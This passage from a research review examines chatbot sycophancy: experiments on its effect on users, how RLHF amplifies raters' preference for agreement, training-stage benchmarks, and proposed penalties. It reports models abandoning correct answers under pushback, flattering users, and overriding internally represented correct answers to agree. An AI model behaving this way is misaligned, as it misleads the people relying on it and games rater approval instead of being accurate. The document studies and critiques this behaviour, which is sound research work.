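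The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect, but did not push people further apart than if they had received no advice. Of 249 experts asked to predict the results, 82.3 per cent expected AI advice to drive people apart.

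Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a slanted adviser passes on useful information, and that users who expect flattery discount it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning, as this explanation predicts. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports a simulation that also fits this explanation. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic fell into false beliefs much less often, though some still did.

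The kind of question probably matters too. A chatbot can tell an investor something new about risk, but when a user describes a quarrel, it has only that user's account. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person.

The two studies also seem to disagree about what users want, but they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and their participants preferred the sycophantic replies. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which already flattered users somewhat, with one that flattered them a lot, and their participants found the second less useful and less enjoyable. If people like validation only up to a point, a developer who follows their ratings will train a chatbot to give that much validation and no more.

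### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace a bias from the raters to the finished model. The reward model learns a score r for each answer from the raters' choices between pairs. In the usual version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

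If raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user in 73 per cent of comparisons, the agreeing answer must score 1 point higher.

Training then looks for the policy π that maximises the average score minus τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, π_base. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly the score counts, and a low temperature makes the policy pursue it harder. (Shapira and colleagues write β for 1/τ.)

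Suppose a user's question contains a false premise, and 30 per cent of the original model's answers go along with it. Agreement earns 1 extra point, the answers are otherwise equally good, and τ is 0.5. Training multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, so the share of answers that agree becomes

0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7) ≈ 76%.

The same calculation for other degrees of bias gives:

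| How often raters prefer agreement | Extra score for agreeing | Share that agree, τ = 1 | Share that agree, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 39% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 49% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 54% | 76% |

A chatbot can learn to give wrong answers even when the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly, because the raters prefer those answers. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this problem does not require the grader to make random errors.

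Training lowers agreement when

E[exp(r/τ) | the answer agrees] < E[exp(r/τ) | the answer corrects],

with both averages taken over the original model's answers. If τ is very large, this just means that corrections have the higher average score. Otherwise, a few very high scores can decide the outcome, as they did for an agent that expected a friendly environment. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine agreeing answers in ten score 0 and the tenth, perhaps an especially charming one, scores 3. Corrections score higher on average, and training at τ = 2 reduces agreement from 30 to 26 per cent. At τ = 0.5, however, agreement rises to 71 per cent.

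A few excellent corrections can have the opposite effect. Suppose raters choose each of nine corrections over an agreeing answer 40 per cent of the time, but choose a tenth 99 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of all comparisons, yet corrections score about 0.09 higher on average, and training reduces agreement at any temperature.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, generating more answers and picking the highest-scoring one made agreement with the user more common. It made agreement rarer on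 the rest.

Raters' bias towards agreeable answers also seems to be uneven. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. It was often largest when the user was right, so much of it was harmless. But when users made mistaken moral claims, raters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in a project designed to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias may therefore depend a great deal on who rates the answers and what instructions they are given.

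### Did preference training cause it?

Developers train a chatbot in several stages. Pre-training produces a base model that predicts text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then teaches it to produce answers that people rate highly. Some developers add a final stage that rewards answers that pass a program's checks.

Researchers often blame preference training for sycophancy, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most of it is already there by then. They tested three open model families at every stage, using three benchmarks that measure different behaviours:

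- In factual caving, the model gives a correct answer and then abandons it under pressure. The benchmark, SycEval, uses mathematical and medical questions and increasingly forceful rebuttals.
- In opinion matching, the model takes the user's side on a political, philosophical or research question. On this benchmark, a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50 per cent.
- In social validation, the model protects the user's self-image, for example by comforting them, avoiding direct advice or accepting a questionable description of events. The benchmark is called ELEPHANT.

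The table shows how often the models behaved in each way:

| Behaviour | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual caving | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion matching | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
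| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social validation | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others, and left one unchanged. Social validation rose sharply after the models learned from example answers. The biggest late increase in opinion matching, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from the final training stage, which did not use human preferences.

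Yang and colleagues also stress that models already had at least 92 per cent of their later sycophancy before preference training. This figure understates the effect preference training can have, because even a neutral model scores 50 per cent on opinion matching. Tülu 3's score on that benchmark rose by 21.4 points from the base model to the final one, and 7.2 of those points, about a third, came from preference training.

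Preferences may also have entered training earlier, because much of the example data came from larger models that had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this influence and that their three small models may not represent larger ones.

Training on example answers can make a chatbot sycophantic, even without ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models to imitate them. The models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and when users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise replies, and the accuracy of those models stayed about the same or improved.

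### Two ways to give in

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted only how often a model changed its answer. That count depends on both how far a suggestion moves the model and how sure the model was to begin with. If a suggestion divides the odds of the right answer by five, a model that favoured that answer three to one will change its answer, but one that favoured it twenty to one won't. The second model looks more independent even though the suggestion moved both equally.

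They measured both quantities in 13 model versions from five families, using multiple-choice questions. A wrong suggestion before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", shifted the answers of every base model. Base models also gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from a stranger with a record of being wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking but made models much more confident in their answers.

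The results were different when the user challenged a correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, however certain it had been. The released models abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their most certain ones.

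Naming an alternative changed the models' answers even more often. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, models that had gone through later training switched to the wrong answer on 12 to 52 per cent of questions they could otherwise answer. They switched on 61 to 100 per cent when the same sentence came as a reply to their correct answer.

Preference training did not have a consistent effect here either. Tülu 3 models were most likely to give in after learning from example answers, and preference training made them less likely to do so. OLMo 2 models became more likely to give in at every stage of training.

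The two studies of training stages got different results for base models. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned 59 to 78 per cent of their correct answers under pressure, more than any later version in the table, while Yao and colleagues found that they usually kept them. Both studies include Tülu 3 and its base model, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that included arguments and citations, and had another model judge the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured the model's probability for each answer directly. A base model might change its answer when given a plausible argument but keep it when the objection gives no reason. Testing both kinds of objection on the same base models, with the same scoring, would show whether this is so.

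Both studies are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, in which training can raise or lower agreement, but neither supports the claim that preference training is the only source of sycophancy. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the effect can be large when a developer changes the balance of rewards. Users noticed the difference within days, and restoring the old version removed it.

### How newer models score

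Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The messages covered facts, moral questions and users' opinions of themselves and their work. Depending on the model, between 0.18 and 47.88 per cent of replies wrongly agreed. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the results show that a chatbot can be capable without being very sycophantic.

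Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased wrongful agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

There is no sign that chatbots in general are becoming more or less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

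### Does the chatbot assume anything?

A sycophantic chatbot might be assuming a helpful world by treating the user's claim as reliable, or the user's approval as evidence that an answer is good. But it might instead have learned a habit of agreeing, without any belief about the user, like the shop agent that conceded its discounts made no sense and soon offered them again.

Models seem to weigh claims partly by how reliable the source is, since they rank a professor above an unreliable stranger, but reliability can't explain all of their behavior. Yao and colleagues found that just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. A user who insisted on an answer moved the models more than the professor did.

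Models may also agree with users without being persuaded. *When the market asks no price* describes research in which models represented the correct answer internally but overrode it to agree with the user. This is evidence against the idea that the models trusted the user's claim, but it does not show whether they expected approval.

Another result fits approval-seeking better. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, the models wrongly agreed with users who seemed closed to disagreement 34.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.0 per cent for users who seemed open to it. A model trying to please would behave this way, but so would one that had learned a separate habit for each kind of user.

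Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one fact at a time while keeping the user's wrong claim the same:

| What the researchers tell the model | If it trusts the claim | If it seeks approval | If it has a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is nearly always wrong on this subject | Agrees less | Little change | Little change |
| An examiner with the correct answers will rate the reply, and the user will never see it | Little change | Agrees less | Little change |
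| The user enjoys being corrected | Little change | Agrees less | Little change |

The researchers would have to compare answers in which the model was equally confident, and check that the extra sentence didn't simply make the model more careful.

To check that a model hasn't just learned a separate habit for each cue, researchers could use labels with no meaning outside the experiment. During training, raters labelled "blue" would reward agreement and raters labelled "green" would reward accuracy. The researchers would then tell the model that the two groups had swapped standards. A model that was predicting its rater's judgement should start agreeing with green raters and correcting blue ones, whereas a model with two habits would go on as before.

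Even if a model is seeking approval, it might not be assuming anything false. If its raters do prefer agreement, it has predicted them correctly. The developer would then be mistaken in assuming that the raters' approval measures quality. OpenAI made this assumption when it let users' positive reactions outweigh its testers' doubts.

### Reducing sycophancy without training contrarians

The most direct remedy is to take points off for agreement. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start:

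λ = τ · log(E[exp(r/τ) | agrees] / E[exp(r/τ) | corrects]),

or zero if this is negative. In the worked example, λ is exactly the 1 extra point that agreement earned, and agreement with the false premise goes back from 76 to 30 per cent. A larger deduction would lower it further.

The formula applies the deduction only when the user is wrong, so someone or something has to recognise a false claim during training. Suppose the system can detect agreement but can't tell whether the user is right. Suppose also that the original model agrees with true claims 90 per cent of the time, and that raters give the same extra point for agreeing with them. With τ at 0.5, training would have these results:

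| Points deducted for agreeing | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 99% |
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 5% | 55% |

The largest deduction nearly eliminates sycophancy, but the model then fails almost half the time to agree with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite earlier work in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy, and they warn that training against an unreliable detector could teach a model to exploit the detector's errors.

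A developer could instead improve the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking that comparisons don't reward agreement where the user needs correcting. Yang and colleagues would start earlier, with the example answers, because these made up all four of the training datasets that most strongly activated their models' internal representation of sycophancy. Many of the highest-scoring texts involved invented characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased".

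Replacing human raters with an AI judge would not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, such as empathy and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions that rewarded them. The judge's instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with such instructions, a small model wrongly agreed 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. With randomly chosen values, the difference could be in either direction.

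A warning label may not protect users much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as strongly. Making the chatbot sound colder would probably not reduce the effect of a sycophantic answer either, since tone made no difference to that effect in the experiments. Training models to sound colder might still help, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training them to be warm made them less accurate.

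Developers also need to test for needless disagreement. A chatbot that disputed every claim would get a perfect score on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' measure of wrongful agreement, so their grader records unwarranted pushback separately. Measures of caving have a similar weakness, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly even though it couldn't correct a real mistake that a user had spotted.

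Yao and colleagues argue that a model responding well to disagreement would keep an answer it was confident in when the user objected without giving a reason, give more weight to credible sources than to discredited ones, and change its answer more readily when it was less confident. None of the 13 models they tested did all of this, but each part was achievable for at least some of them.
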